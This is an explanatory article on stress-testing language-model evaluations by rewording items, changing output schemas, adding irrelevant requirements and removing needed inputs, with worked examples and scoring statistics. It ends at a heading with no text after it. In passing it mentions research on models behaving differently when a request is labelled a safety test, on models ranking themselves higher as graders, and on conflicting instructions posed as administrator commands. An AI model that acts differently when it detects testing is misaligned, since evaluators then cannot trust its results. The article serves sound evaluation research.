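# Stress-testing language-model evaluations by rephrasing, schema change, irrelevant requirements and missing inputs

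## What does a stress test change, and what must stay the same?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring what such a program can do. A stress test repeats the measurement after a controlled change. The tester rewords the questions, changes the required output format, adds a requirement irrelevant to the solution, or withholds a fact needed for the answer. The tester then compares the same model's new score with its old one. If the score stays about the same, the model's competence probably does not depend on the detail that changed. If the score falls, the model may have relied on that detail, but the changed test may also be harder, or the drop may be due to chance.

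An arithmetic test might ask, "A shop buys 12 boxes of paper at 8 euros each and pays 15 euros for delivery. What is the total cost?" The boxes cost 96 euros, so the total is 111 euros. The question and the rule for marking the response make up one item. The item's gold answer, the response that the test counts as correct, is 111.

### What a score is evidence of

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the gold answer. Only the task and the metric can be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls the phenomenon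 a construct, a social science term for a quantity that nobody can measure directly, as one can measure height, and that a score indicates imperfectly.

A benchmark's items are also a sample from a much larger set of questions that its makers could have used, and the choice of items can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to its performance with larger numbers. Benchmarks usually cover even less of the possible variation in wording and format. Human examinations rarely repeat a question in different wordings, and have little reason to, but language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt (the text that the model receives). About 21 per cent of the reviewed benchmarks used structured responses such as JSON,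 a notation of named fields, for at least some items. On those items, a model that solves the problem but formats its answer incorrectly can appear to have failed to solve it. Only 16 per cent of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

A score of 90 per cent therefore means that one model, under one set of conditions, gave the gold answer on nine items in ten. The score is often a reasonable basis for predicting that the model would do as well on a reworded version of the test, and a stress test can check that prediction.

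### Distribution shift and operators

The general name for the danger is distribution shift. A distribution is how often different inputs and their correct answers occur, and a shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it is later used on. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a program that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test, and the test result if there is one. The order itself predicts disease, so if the hospital changes its testing policy, the program may do worse even though nothing about the disease has changed.

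Their example also shows why someone has to decide which shifts are worth testing. If the hospital's testing policy can change without limit, the worst case is that it tests all its healthy patients and none of the sick ones, which is absurd. Thams and colleagues therefore ask for domain knowledge to identify plausible shifts and for a limit on their size. Some stress tests of language models grade their changes on a stated scale of severity for much the same reason.

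One could instead wait and watch the model in use. But deployed systems often get correct labels late or not at all, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out, and a visible shift in the inputs does not reveal how much damage it does. Their remedy is to reproduce the shift on a controlled baseline with known labels. An operator does this for a benchmark. It is a stated rule that turns an original item into a changed one, and the tester applies it across the whole test and not just to items that look promising. If x is the prompt and r the marking rule, then

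T(x, r) = (x′, r′).

The marking rule belongs in the formula because some changes alter what counts as correct. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler form for tests of invariance, in which the input x becomes T(x) and the label y stays the same. The robot-control benchmark in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) likewise requires the transformation to shift the evaluation distribution while preserving the task objective and the success criterion. Everything outside the operator also has to stay fixed, including the model version, the sampling settings and any worked examples in the prompt. Otherwise the tester cannot tell which change affected the score.

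Because each changed item has an original, the tester can compare them pair by pair. A flip is a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between two versions of an item. Flips can cancel out in the average score. If ten items in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the score stays the same. Some flips occur even when the prompt hasn't changed, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The noise floor is the amount of apparent change to expect from this randomness alone.

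### Keeping the answer and changing it

A change can be answer-preserving, which leaves the gold answer the same, or answer-changing, which makes a different response correct, such as another number or a statement that information is missing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) covers both in CheckList, a method for testing language software using only its inputs and outputs. An invariance test applies a change that should not affect the prediction, and a directional expectation test applies one that should move the prediction in a known way, or at least not in the wrong way.

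One of their tasks was sentiment analysis, which means classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping Cuba for Canada in a tweet to an airline should not change the classification, and appending "You are lame." should not make it more positive. Among the commercial services on sale in November 2019, Google's failed 20.8 per cent of the location swaps and Microsoft's failed 7.0 per cent. When the testers added negative phrases, Google's sentiment score rose appreciably in 34.6 per cent of cases and Microsoft's in 0.8 per cent.

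Both test types derive from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester checks a relation between two outputs instead of checking each output against a known answer. They therefore work on unlabelled text, but a directional test may set only a bound ("not more positive") and no gold answer. In other cases, the change does determine the answer. For example, if the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, replacing England with Turkey in just one of them makes "not duplicates" the correct label.

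An evaluation needs both changes that preserve the answer and changes that alter it. A program that returned 111 to every prompt about boxes would pass every answer-preserving version of the shop problem, and only a change in the gold answer would expose it. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as robust if its prediction stays the same when the label does and changes when the label changes. The study altered grade-school mathematics problems in 13 ways, with about 100 items for each, and gave the models no worked examples. GPT-5 flipped on 1.6 per cent of items on average across the 13 kinds of change, but on 7 per cent for negation. Several forms of negation alter a condition of the problem and so require a new answer. The figures were 2 and 9 per cent for DeepSeek R1, and 5.5 and 18 per cent for the largest Llama 3.1 model. One percentage point on a single kind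 of change is about one item, so small differences between kinds mean little. The gap for negation is less likely to be due to chance, because it appears in all five models tested.

Passing a stress test is weaker evidence than failing one. When the commercial sentiment services passed some simple fairness checks, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail those checks.

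A changed item can keep its gold answer and still become easier or harder. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, uses rephrasing, distracting sentences and format switches among its operators. It warns that image, layout and format operations can change a task's difficulty and may occasionally alter content that bears on the answer. So changed items need a validity check before use, such as a test that the meaning is intact.

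### One item under four operators

Suppose the shop problem ends with an instruction to show the calculation and put the result in a field named `total`. The four operators then give these versions.

| Operator | Changed item | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Delivery of an order costs 15 euros. The order consists of 12 boxes of paper, each priced at 8 euros. How much does the shop pay altogether?" | 111 |
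| Schema change | Original question, but the result goes in a field named `amount_due` inside another field named `invoice` | 111, in the new place |
| Side-requirement | Original question, plus "Use no exclamation marks." | 111 |
| Missing input | "A shop buys 12 boxes of paper at 8 euros each and pays for delivery. What is the total cost?" | 96 euros plus an unknown delivery charge |

Rephrasing rewords an item while keeping its meaning, quantities and gold answer. It tests whether the model's success depends on the wording rather than on the quantities and the relations between them.

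A schema specifies the fields, names, types and structure of an output, or of the arguments that a model supplies to a tool. Changing it tests whether success depends on one particular interface. If the field `total` is renamed `amount_due`, the correct number is still 111, but the marking program must look for the new name or it will reject every correct response. Some systems enforce a schema by constrained decoding, which at each step of generation blocks every token (a word or fragment of a word) that would break the required format. This can guarantee a well-formed `amount_due`, but the amount may still be wrong.

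A side-requirement is an added instruction that the solution does not depend on, such as a rule against exclamation marks in the answer to an addition problem. It tests whether the model loses track of the task when it must also meet other demands. Evaluators should grade the sum and the punctuation separately, because a single grade would count a stray exclamation mark as an arithmetic error.

A missing input is a fact, file, image, argument or tool that the task needs and the model does not have. The hypothesis is that the model will not detect the gap and will give a complete answer anyway. If the tester deletes the whole delivery clause, the item becomes an ordinary complete problem with the gold answer 96. If the tester deletes only the price, no single number is right: 96 omits a charge that the text mentions, and the model can reach 111, which the old marking rule would accept, only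 by guessing or by remembering the original. The schema must also allow the correct response, which a `total` field that accepts only numbers would not do.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies both classes of change to the same 100 grade-school problems, expanding them into 4,473 tests. Six families of change preserve the answer. A seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse or flag it. A numerical comparison is enough to mark the first six, but a language model judges the seventh on a four-point scale from a confident answer to an explicit rejection of the question. Golsefid's reasons for the families are close to those above and include invariance to rewording, independence from formatting and recognition of unanswerability. One family adds instructions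 that contradict the task, such as an order to ignore part of it. This is harsher than a side-requirement such as a ban on exclamation marks, which leaves the task unchanged.

### Why models with equal scores can differ under stress

Two models may both answer 111 and both score 90 per cent on the benchmark, while only one of them still answers correctly after the changes. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Because the ordinary test score doesn't distinguish between these models, arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

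D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 5. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well, but they imply different epidemics later on. In the example the researchers plot, two fits agree on the early data but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

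Their language experiment used BERT, a text model with 340 million parameters. They trained it five times from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This gave 100 models that differed only in their seeds. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent. Scores varied substantially more on most of the stress tests, which included misspellings, negations and sentence pairs with misleading word overlap. A model's rank on the standard test generally predicted its rank under stress only weakly, with a correlation of 0.08 for one word-overlap test and 0.40 for one spelling test. A correlation is hard to detect when standard-test scores span only one point, but a developer who chooses a model by those scores faces the same difficulty. Similarly, among 50 image classifiers that differed only in seed, the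 standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

BERT is small and old, and outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model a hundred times to repeat the exercise. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) provides some newer support. It shows two fine-tunings of one large language model that both reach 60 per cent accuracy, although only 20 per cent of their individual predictions overlap. D'Amour and colleagues advise reading a stress-test result as a statement about one trained model, not about its architecture or training method.

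### Differences that no operator names

A stress test can only make changes that someone has identified, but real use also differs from a benchmark in ways that nobody has identified. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) splits distribution shift into an observable and an unobservable part. A variable can be unobservable because it lies outside the text, like the writer's identity or intention. It can also be in the text, and plain to a human reader, but missing from the model's numerical representation of it.

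One experiment tested what happens when an evaluator corrects only for the observable differences between the original and new data. The original data were MATH, a set of competition problems that were probably in GPT-4.1's training data. The new data were two altered versions of MATH, one with surface changes, such as different numbers, and one with changes to the underlying logic. A standard method predicts performance on the new problems by reweighting results on the old ones so that the old set resembles the new. It overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both versions, but by less on the one with surface changes.

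Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the size of the error:

(estimated loss − true loss)² ≤ ρ² · C_Y² · C_D² · σ² · ν².

Loss measures how badly the model does. The evaluator can compute σ and ν from the data. σ reflects how poorly the observable variables predict the loss, and ν reflects how unevenly the old data cover the new. C_Y is how much the omitted variables would improve predictions of the model's errors, C_D is how much they would help tell new data from old, and ρ is the degree to which the two go together. The bias is zero if either C_Y or C_D is zero, so an omitted factor distorts the estimate only if it affects the model's errors and is more common in one setting than in the other. The evaluator cannot compute these three values from the available data, so they must either assume a plausible range or obtain correct answers from the new setting and work backwards.

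A stress test has the advantage of coming with gold answers for the changed items and needing no reweighting. But it is still difficult to predict performance in real use from the result. Orders for boxes of paper may arrive as scanned invoices, with a discount in a footnote or two currencies on one page, and the four operators don't cover any of these cases.

Researchers can measure how well an artificial change stands in for a real one if they have data from both. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for medical images. Its proposed stress test, which generates altered versions of the images, correctly predicted the direction of the real change in performance in every case where the scanner differed, but in only 83 per cent of cases where the patients' sex differed. When the real test set consisted of female patients, none of the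 stress-testing methods consistently matched the results on it.

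## How is a changed test item made and checked?

A changed item starts as a seed item from an existing test. Each of Golsefid's grade-school problems has a single verified number as its answer, so a lower score after a change can't come from disagreement about the right answer. Golsefid makes each kind of change at five levels, so even a small set of seeds becomes a large test that every model has to answer in full.

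The tester should choose the seed items before seeing how the changed versions turn out. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, study whether models behave differently when the same request is labelled as a safety test or as ordinary use. They recommend drawing the sample, and grading each item's difficulty with a reference model, before anyone writes a variant. Otherwise testers may unintentionally favour items that produce the most striking failures. Some changes also work only on certain items. For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), researchers read 500 competition problems and found 58 from which they could remove a necessary condition, so results on those 58 are weak evidence about the other 442.

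### Edits by rule and edits by model

The simplest way to make a variant is to have a program apply a fixed rule. The catalogue in *perturber* (Tran, 2026) lists 68 edits in 11 families, from typos and doubled spaces to reordered schema fields. Most are deterministic, so the same text, settings and random seed always give the same result. This matters because an edit's name doesn't define it precisely. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which applies such edits to popular benchmarks, gave each word a 50 per cent chance of a typo, while another study might use "typos" to mean one per sentence.

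Rules are narrow and ignore meaning unless the programmer builds in exceptions. Romanou and colleagues stop their typo operator from changing equations, and Tran's operator for deleting common words keeps question words and negations. Rules also can't write a natural paraphrase or a plausible distraction. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a catalogue of 23 operators for testing judges, language models that grade other models' responses. Only 4 follow a fixed rule, such as swapping the order of two candidate responses. The other 19 use a model to make edits such as changing the tone or inserting factual errors. For each operator, the catalogue specifies what it changes, when it applies, how to check the result, and whether the judge's verdict should stay the same or move in a stated direction.

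A model that paraphrases a question may also make it easier. Romanou and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did this to some questions by standardising their language. If so, a small drop in scores after paraphrasing would understate how much wording matters.

The choice of model to write the changes also matters. Hassell and colleagues generated their changes once with Qwen 3.8 Max and once with Kimi K3. For changes that should have made no difference, the rate of altered verdicts differed between the two sets by only 0.5 percentage points on average. For changes that made a response worse, the rate at which judges noticed differed by 7.5 points. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged answers to grade-school problems, it caught 48.6 per cent of the harmful changes written by Qwen and 67.6 per cent of those written by Kimi. Presumably some ways of spoiling an answer are much easier to spot than others.

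### Checking the numbers, the meaning and the gold answer

In Golsefid, each candidate must pass several checks in sequence. One is that the quantities needed for the answer are still there. This would catch a shop problem that had lost its delivery charge, but it would miss "A shop buys 12 boxes of paper for 8 euros in all and pays 15 euros for delivery", which keeps all three numbers while changing the total cost to 23 euros.

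For most families of change, a language model therefore also tests entailment, meaning whether the original text must be true if the changed text is. Because the test runs in only one direction, it can miss added text that changes the answer. If the tester adds "The shop uses a voucher for 10 euros off", every original statement remains true, but the answer falls to 101. So a model acting as judge also has to confirm that a rewording keeps the content and the answer, or that added text is irrelevant.

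The surest way to check the gold answer is to solve the changed item again. In *TrustDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, the validator recomputes the answers from the evidence instead of relying on the record of how the item was built. If the change adds a distractor, the validator also computes the answer a model would reach by misusing it. If that answer matches the right one, the item cannot reveal the mistake.

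*Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) describes a similar process for adding irrelevant conditions, in which a second model accepts or rejects the draft after every step. The second model can reject a draft for including a phrase such as "but he doesn't buy any", which shows that the condition is unnecessary.

### Silent changes

A rewording can pass all of this and still ask for something slightly different. Burnat and Davidson's rubric of May 2026 asks four questions about a pair of wordings: whether they have the same intent, are equally difficult, would meet with the same decision to comply or refuse, and would release the same content if answered. The answers feed into a score from 1 to 5, and a pair needs at least 4 to count as equivalent. The rubric also lists common failures, which might look like this in the shop problem:

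| What changes | Original request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "What is the total cost?" | "List the cost of each part of the order." |
| Requested form | "What is the total cost?" | "Write a program that prints the total cost." |
| Audience | "Explain the total cost." | "Explain the total cost to a seven-year-old." |
| Kind of question | "How does the shop work out the total?" | "Why does the shop work out the total?" |
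| Identity | "What is the total in euros?" | "What is the total in the local currency?" |

In real cases, the change in meaning is often subtler. In one of Burnat and Davidson's pairs, the first question is at what blood alcohol concentration people are typically unsafe to drive, and the second is which levels correlate with impaired driving. They give the pair a 4 because the first wording calls for a single threshold, while the second invites a longer answer about several levels. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), the negated questions that failed validation did so mainly because of the single word "never", which the judge took to add a claim about time.

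Judges can also be too lenient. In one of Tran's examples, Llama-3.3-70B judged that a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" kept its meaning, even though the rewrite begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran's table cuts the rewrite off there, so the full version might keep the meaning, but that seems unlikely.

### What the checks found

Golsefid's generator produced 5,673 candidates, of which 4,473 (78.9 per cent) passed every gate. All the gates were automatic, and Golsefid lists the lack of human validation as a limitation.

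Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions with typos, deleted words, merged words or split words, and reported that 99.8 per cent kept all crucial information. Typical causes of the five failures were a broken phrase such as "greater than", or a missing "of" or "to" that left the relation between two quantities unclear.

The two percentages measure different things. Golsefid's is the share of raw candidates that survived, and a low share may simply mean that the gates were strict. Romanou and colleagues estimate the share of edited items that are sound, so the remaining 0.2 per cent is the estimated share of faulty items left in the test.

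That estimate may be optimistic. Three expert annotators labelled a smaller sample of 35 items for each combination of benchmark and edit, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94 per cent of the time. If that figure refers to the same yes-or-no decision, the annotators must have flagged about one item in twenty that GPT-5 passed, because GPT-5 flagged almost nothing. Most of the edits would still be sound.

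The result also depends on what the judge is asked. In Tran's check, Llama-3.3-70B accepted only 74 per cent of word-level edits, a family that includes the four kinds above. It checked whether the meaning was the same, whereas GPT-5 checked whether the question still led to the same gold answer. The second criterion suits an answer-preserving operator better, because an awkwardly worded question with a clear answer is still a fair test. Tran's rates also come from only six input texts.

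Model judges can also be too strict. *FaithformBench* (2026) corrupts steps in mathematical arguments, so a change is valid if it makes the step wrong. A panel of models judged 97.8 per cent of 12,784 corruptions effective. People labelled 219 of these corruptions and disagreed with GPT-5.2 on nine. In seven of the nine, GPT-5.2 had rejected a corruption that the person accepted.

A checker that approves everything would also have a high pass rate, so checkers should be tested on some items that ought to fail. Romanou and colleagues mixed deliberately poor paraphrases into the set their annotators rated. Tran gave the judge edits that change the content, and it classified 15 per cent of them as equivalent on average, compared with 67 per cent of the edits meant to preserve meaning. Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, since any judge will pass two nearly identical texts.

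Rejecting paraphrases that fail the check can bias the test set. If a checker tends to reject unusual wording, the remaining paraphrases will be the milder ones, and models will look more robust than they are. Burnat and Davidson propose running the analysis with loose, normal and strict thresholds for equivalence. If the conclusion changes with the threshold, it isn't stable enough to support a strong claim.

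### Requested and achieved severity

A tester may ask a model for a heavy paraphrase and get a light one. Golsefid therefore labels each item with the severity it achieved. If the generator was aiming for level 3 and the result measures as level 2, it counts as level 2. For five of the seven families, the measure is

s = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters in the two texts and T is their combined length. Changing "What is the total cost?" to "What's the total cost?" leaves 21 matching characters, and the two questions have 45 characters between them. So s = 1 − 42/45, or about 0.07.

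Anyone can recompute this number, but it is a poor guide to difficulty. Putting the question in capitals changes nearly every letter but hardly bothers a human reader. Adding irrelevant text of the same length as the original gives s = 1/3, although every original word is still in place. Golsefid sets separate bands for each family, so level 3 for typos and level 3 for added text may involve different amounts of change.

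The other two families don't use the formula. Golsefid grades conflicting instructions by how forceful they are, from a mild "perhaps" to a command supposedly from an administrator. The five levels of unanswerable question are different kinds rather than grades.

People can also check severity by comparing model-written answers with human-written ones. For *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), a model and a human expert each wrote answers with increasing degrees of error. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each answer rated 85 per cent of the pairs as ties. They saw answers to only 20 questions, and a tie in quality at each level doesn't show that the steps between levels are equal.

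### One model in three jobs

Suppose a model misreads the shop problem and takes the 15 euros to be the delivery charge for each box. Its paraphrase then says "delivery costs 15 euros per box". When asked whether the two versions mean the same thing, the model approves the paraphrase because it understood the original that way. A tested model that solves the new problem correctly will answer 276, which counts as a failure because it doesn't match the original gold answer of 111. If the first model also marks the answers, without a fixed gold answer, it may accept 276 and reject 111. The paraphrase, the check and the marking would then all repeat the same misreading, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

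Two papers provide some direct evidence of such bias. *Silencer* (2025) finds that benchmarks tend to favour the models that wrote them, in mathematical reasoning and language understanding. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), which mainly concerns machine translation, models wrote the test material and also graded the results. Each model ranked itself higher than its peers did, and the bias from writing compounded the bias from grading. Having a different model paraphrase the material might help, but would introduce that model's own biases.

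In several of the studies above, one model did at least two of these jobs. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in Brittlebench and also graded their quality. Three people rated them too, and gave about 98 per cent of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. Burnat and Davidson planned an audit by three human annotators but used Qwen2.5-32B instead in their pilot. The model approved all 20 pairs and also classified the tested models' responses. In Golsefid's study, GPT-4o mini marked the responses to unanswerable questions and was also one of the four models tested.

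Hassell and colleagues let the user assign a different model to each job, which is an easy precaution. It doesn't guarantee independence, because models trained on similar text may well misread an item in the same way. A new judge can also introduce new errors. When Burnat and Davidson tried Llama-Guard-3-8B as a second judge, it labelled 45 per cent of empty responses unsafe, apparently reacting to the request rather than the response. Recomputing the answer and having people check a sample are better safeguards, because neither relies on another model's reading of the text.

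### Matched controls

A valid item can still change two things at once. Adding "Use no exclamation marks." to the shop problem introduces a requirement and lengthens the prompt. A matched control adds the same amount of text without the requirement. If a model scores 90 per cent on the originals, 86 with neutral text and 84 with the requirement, the extra text accounts for four points of the drop and the requirement for two. If the operator adds information as well as length, as a schema with detailed field descriptions does, the control should supply the same information in another form, such as prose.

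*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) varies how closely misleading records resemble the right one. To isolate the effect of this change, the researchers put 300 records in every prompt, used neutral filler to bring each misleading record to the same word count, and placed the right record equally often near the beginning, middle and end. They also measured the similarity of the names directly to confirm that the intended change had taken place.

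Controls also need checking. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) compared relevant legal passages with irrelevant ones meant to be equally long, but the first irrelevant passages were about a quarter of the intended length. The rebuilt control had a median length of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the relevant text, but 11 of 398 rows still included a section from the relevant set.

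Equal length isn't sufficient either, because the filler itself can affect the result. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, scored 59.1 per cent on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU without filler and 57.5 per cent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text. Accuracy fell to 53.9 per cent when the researchers hid that text from the model but kept the gap it occupied, and to 36 per cent with the same length of blank space. A tester who used blank space as the control for added text would badly overestimate how much length alone reduces accuracy.

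Another way to test whether added text is neutral is to measure its average effect on accuracy. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) sampled 30 responses to each question with and without added context, across 26 models, and found that the differences in correct answers centred near zero. This check is useful for a study of how consistent answers are, but it would be circular in a study of whether irrelevant text lowers accuracy, because it would exclude the text that does.

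### When there should be no answer

Most of these checks don't work for an item with an input removed. The number check would reject the item for lacking the number the tester meant to remove, and the original gold answer no longer applies. The tester has to establish that the original item had an answer and that the new version has none under any reasonable reading.

*CogMath* (2025) gives an example of a changed item that is hard to check. In the original, a shopper must choose between boots and two pairs of heels, which together cost five dollars less than the boots. One pair of heels costs 33 dollars and the other twice as much, so the boots cost 104 dollars. The changed version omits the five-dollar difference. A reader who assumes that the two options cost the same will answer 99 dollars, so the checker has to decide whether that assumption is reasonable. It probably isn't, since people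 often choose between things at different prices.

One useful test of an item with a missing input is to fill the gap in two ways that both fit the text and see whether the answers differ. In the shop problem without its delivery price, a charge of 10 euros gives a total of 106 and a charge of 20 gives 116, so the item passes. A problem that leaves out the number of days in a week would fail, because every reader knows it.

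*TreeCut* (2025) avoids the need for judgement by building problems as trees, in which a single path of steps leads from the root to the unknown quantity. For example, paper costs 8 euros, a pen costs 3 euros less than paper, and ink costs twice as much as a pen. Removing the second fact makes it impossible to work out the price of ink. The changed problem is certain to lack necessary information, but the method covers only problems with this artificial structure.

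For other problems, a person or a model has to judge whether the question can still be answered. Golsefid uses a separate check in which a model confirms that the question has become unanswerable. A model that habitually fills gaps with assumptions is a poor choice for this check, because it would tend to judge the most tempting items answerable and reject them, which would leave an easier test.

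*RefusalBench* (2025) requires unanimous agreement from its automatic checks, and a human expert then audits 180 of the accepted items for each benchmark. The expert also checks the expected behaviour, since a mild change should leave the question answerable and a stronger one should lead to a refusal. This audit can find bad items that passed the automatic checks, but not good items that they rejected. Because there is only one annotator, there is also no way to tell how often a second expert would have disagreed.

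## How is robustness scored?

Suppose a tester rewords 200 items and a model answers both versions of each. Every item then falls into one of four groups.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Wrong before | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The model gets 160 of the original items right and 156 of the reworded ones, so its score falls only from 80 to 78 per cent. But 36 items flipped, and how robust the model looks depends on how the tester counts them.

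### Five figures from one table

| Figure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score | (20 − 16) / 200 | 2 points | How much lower is the score on the new version? |
| Flip rate | (20 + 16) / 200 | 18 per cent | On how many items does the result differ? |
| Loss among first successes | 20 / 160 | 12.5 per cent | How often does a right answer turn wrong? |
| Right on both | 140 / 200 | 70 per cent | How often is the model right whichever version it gets? |
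| McNemar's statistic | (20 − 16)² / (20 + 16) | 0.44 | Do losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain? |

Someone choosing a model by its benchmark score may need only the drop. A firm accountable for each invoice it processes would care more about the flip rate, which is nine times as large because gains offset most of the losses in the drop. The third figure excludes the 16 gains, so it can be high even if the change produces as many gains as losses.

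A model's scores before and after a change don't determine the share of items it gets right on both versions. If it scores 80 per cent before and 78 per cent after, that share could be anywhere from 58 per cent, if it fails no item twice, to 78 per cent, if it also got right before the change every item it gets right after.

McNemar's test asks whether the flips lean in one direction. If the rewording hurts as often as it helps, each flip is like a coin toss, and 36 flips should split about 18 to 18. The statistic is

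χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of losses and c the number of gains. A split of 20 to 16 gives 0.44, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The 164 items with the same result both times don't enter the formula, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference. That study also applies a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it. Here the correction lowers the statistic to 0.25.

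The formula is an approximation that works badly when there are few flips. If a model lost four items and gained none, its score on 200 items would also fall by 2 points, but χ² would be 4, just over the threshold. Yet four coins all land the same way one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by computing the coin-toss probabilities exactly. In one of its comparisons, the net change in accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points, but the flips were lopsided enough to be significant. A small test can also give a significant result. In a 20-item example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method succeeds on eight items where another fails, and fails on one where the other succeeds. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 per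 cent of the time.

A statistic of 0.44 doesn't show that the rewording is harmless either. The drop in the worked table has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 3 points, so a 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4. If the tester had used different items for the two versions, the standard error would be about 4 points, because one version might have had easier items by chance.

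*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare each model's results on original and reworded benchmarks, and Kendall's τ to compare the two leaderboards. τ is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. In this study, two rankings count as strictly equivalent if τ is above 0.9. With ten models there are 45 pairs, so at most two can swap.

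### How chance imitates fragility

All five figures treat each item as either right or wrong, but a model that picks its words partly at random has some probability of answering correctly. If that probability is 0.9, two runs of the same prompt will give different results 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and five runs will all be correct 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Some stress tests give credit for an item only if the model gets every version right. With five paraphrases, such a test would score this model at 59 per cent even if paraphrasing had no effect.

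Chance alone could also have produced the worked table. Suppose a model always gets 122 of the 200 items right, always gets 6 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 72. If it takes the original test twice, the expected result is 140 items right both times, 18 flips in each direction and 24 items wrong both times, which is almost exactly the table above. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and whose answers depend on the wording of 36 items, could also produce the table. To tell these two models apart, the tester has to run the same prompt more than once.

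*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest with unchanged prompts. Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18. If the second run had used a reworded prompt, a tester might have attributed all seven changes to the wording. Opus 5 did not wrongly reject any of the valid counterparts of these problems in either run. A noise floor measured on items a model finds easy would therefore be much too low for items it finds hard.

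Testers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Repeated runs then mostly agree, but if an answer still changes when the prompt is edited, this doesn't show that the particular edit under test was responsible. If a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, almost any edit, even an extra space, could change which one it picks. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that lowering the temperature can also change the average score, whereas averaging over repeated runs does not.

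### Testing only the items a model got right

Some testers change only the items that a model answered correctly, because a failed item can't get worse. This makes accuracy appear to drop whenever some of those correct answers were lucky.

Suppose a model always gets half the items right and has a 0.6 chance on each of the others. It should score 80 per cent in every run. But the proportion of first-run successes that it repeats in an identical second run is

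(0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.6²) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

So 15 per cent of the successes fail when rerun with the same prompt. Retesting only the failures has the opposite effect. Each failed item has a 0.6 chance of success, so 60 per cent of them should succeed on the second run, and a useless change to the prompt would appear to have fixed them.

The 12.5 per cent loss in the worked table could also be largely due to chance. The model that has an even chance of answering 72 of the items correctly would, on average, miss 11.4 per cent of the items it first got right if it retook the original test.

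To separate the effect of rewording from run-to-run variation, evaluators can select the items a model answers correctly in one run, then test those items again with both the original and the reworded prompts. If the model answers 85 per cent of them correctly with the original prompt and 80 per cent with the reworded one, the rewording accounts for a loss of 5 points, not 20.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

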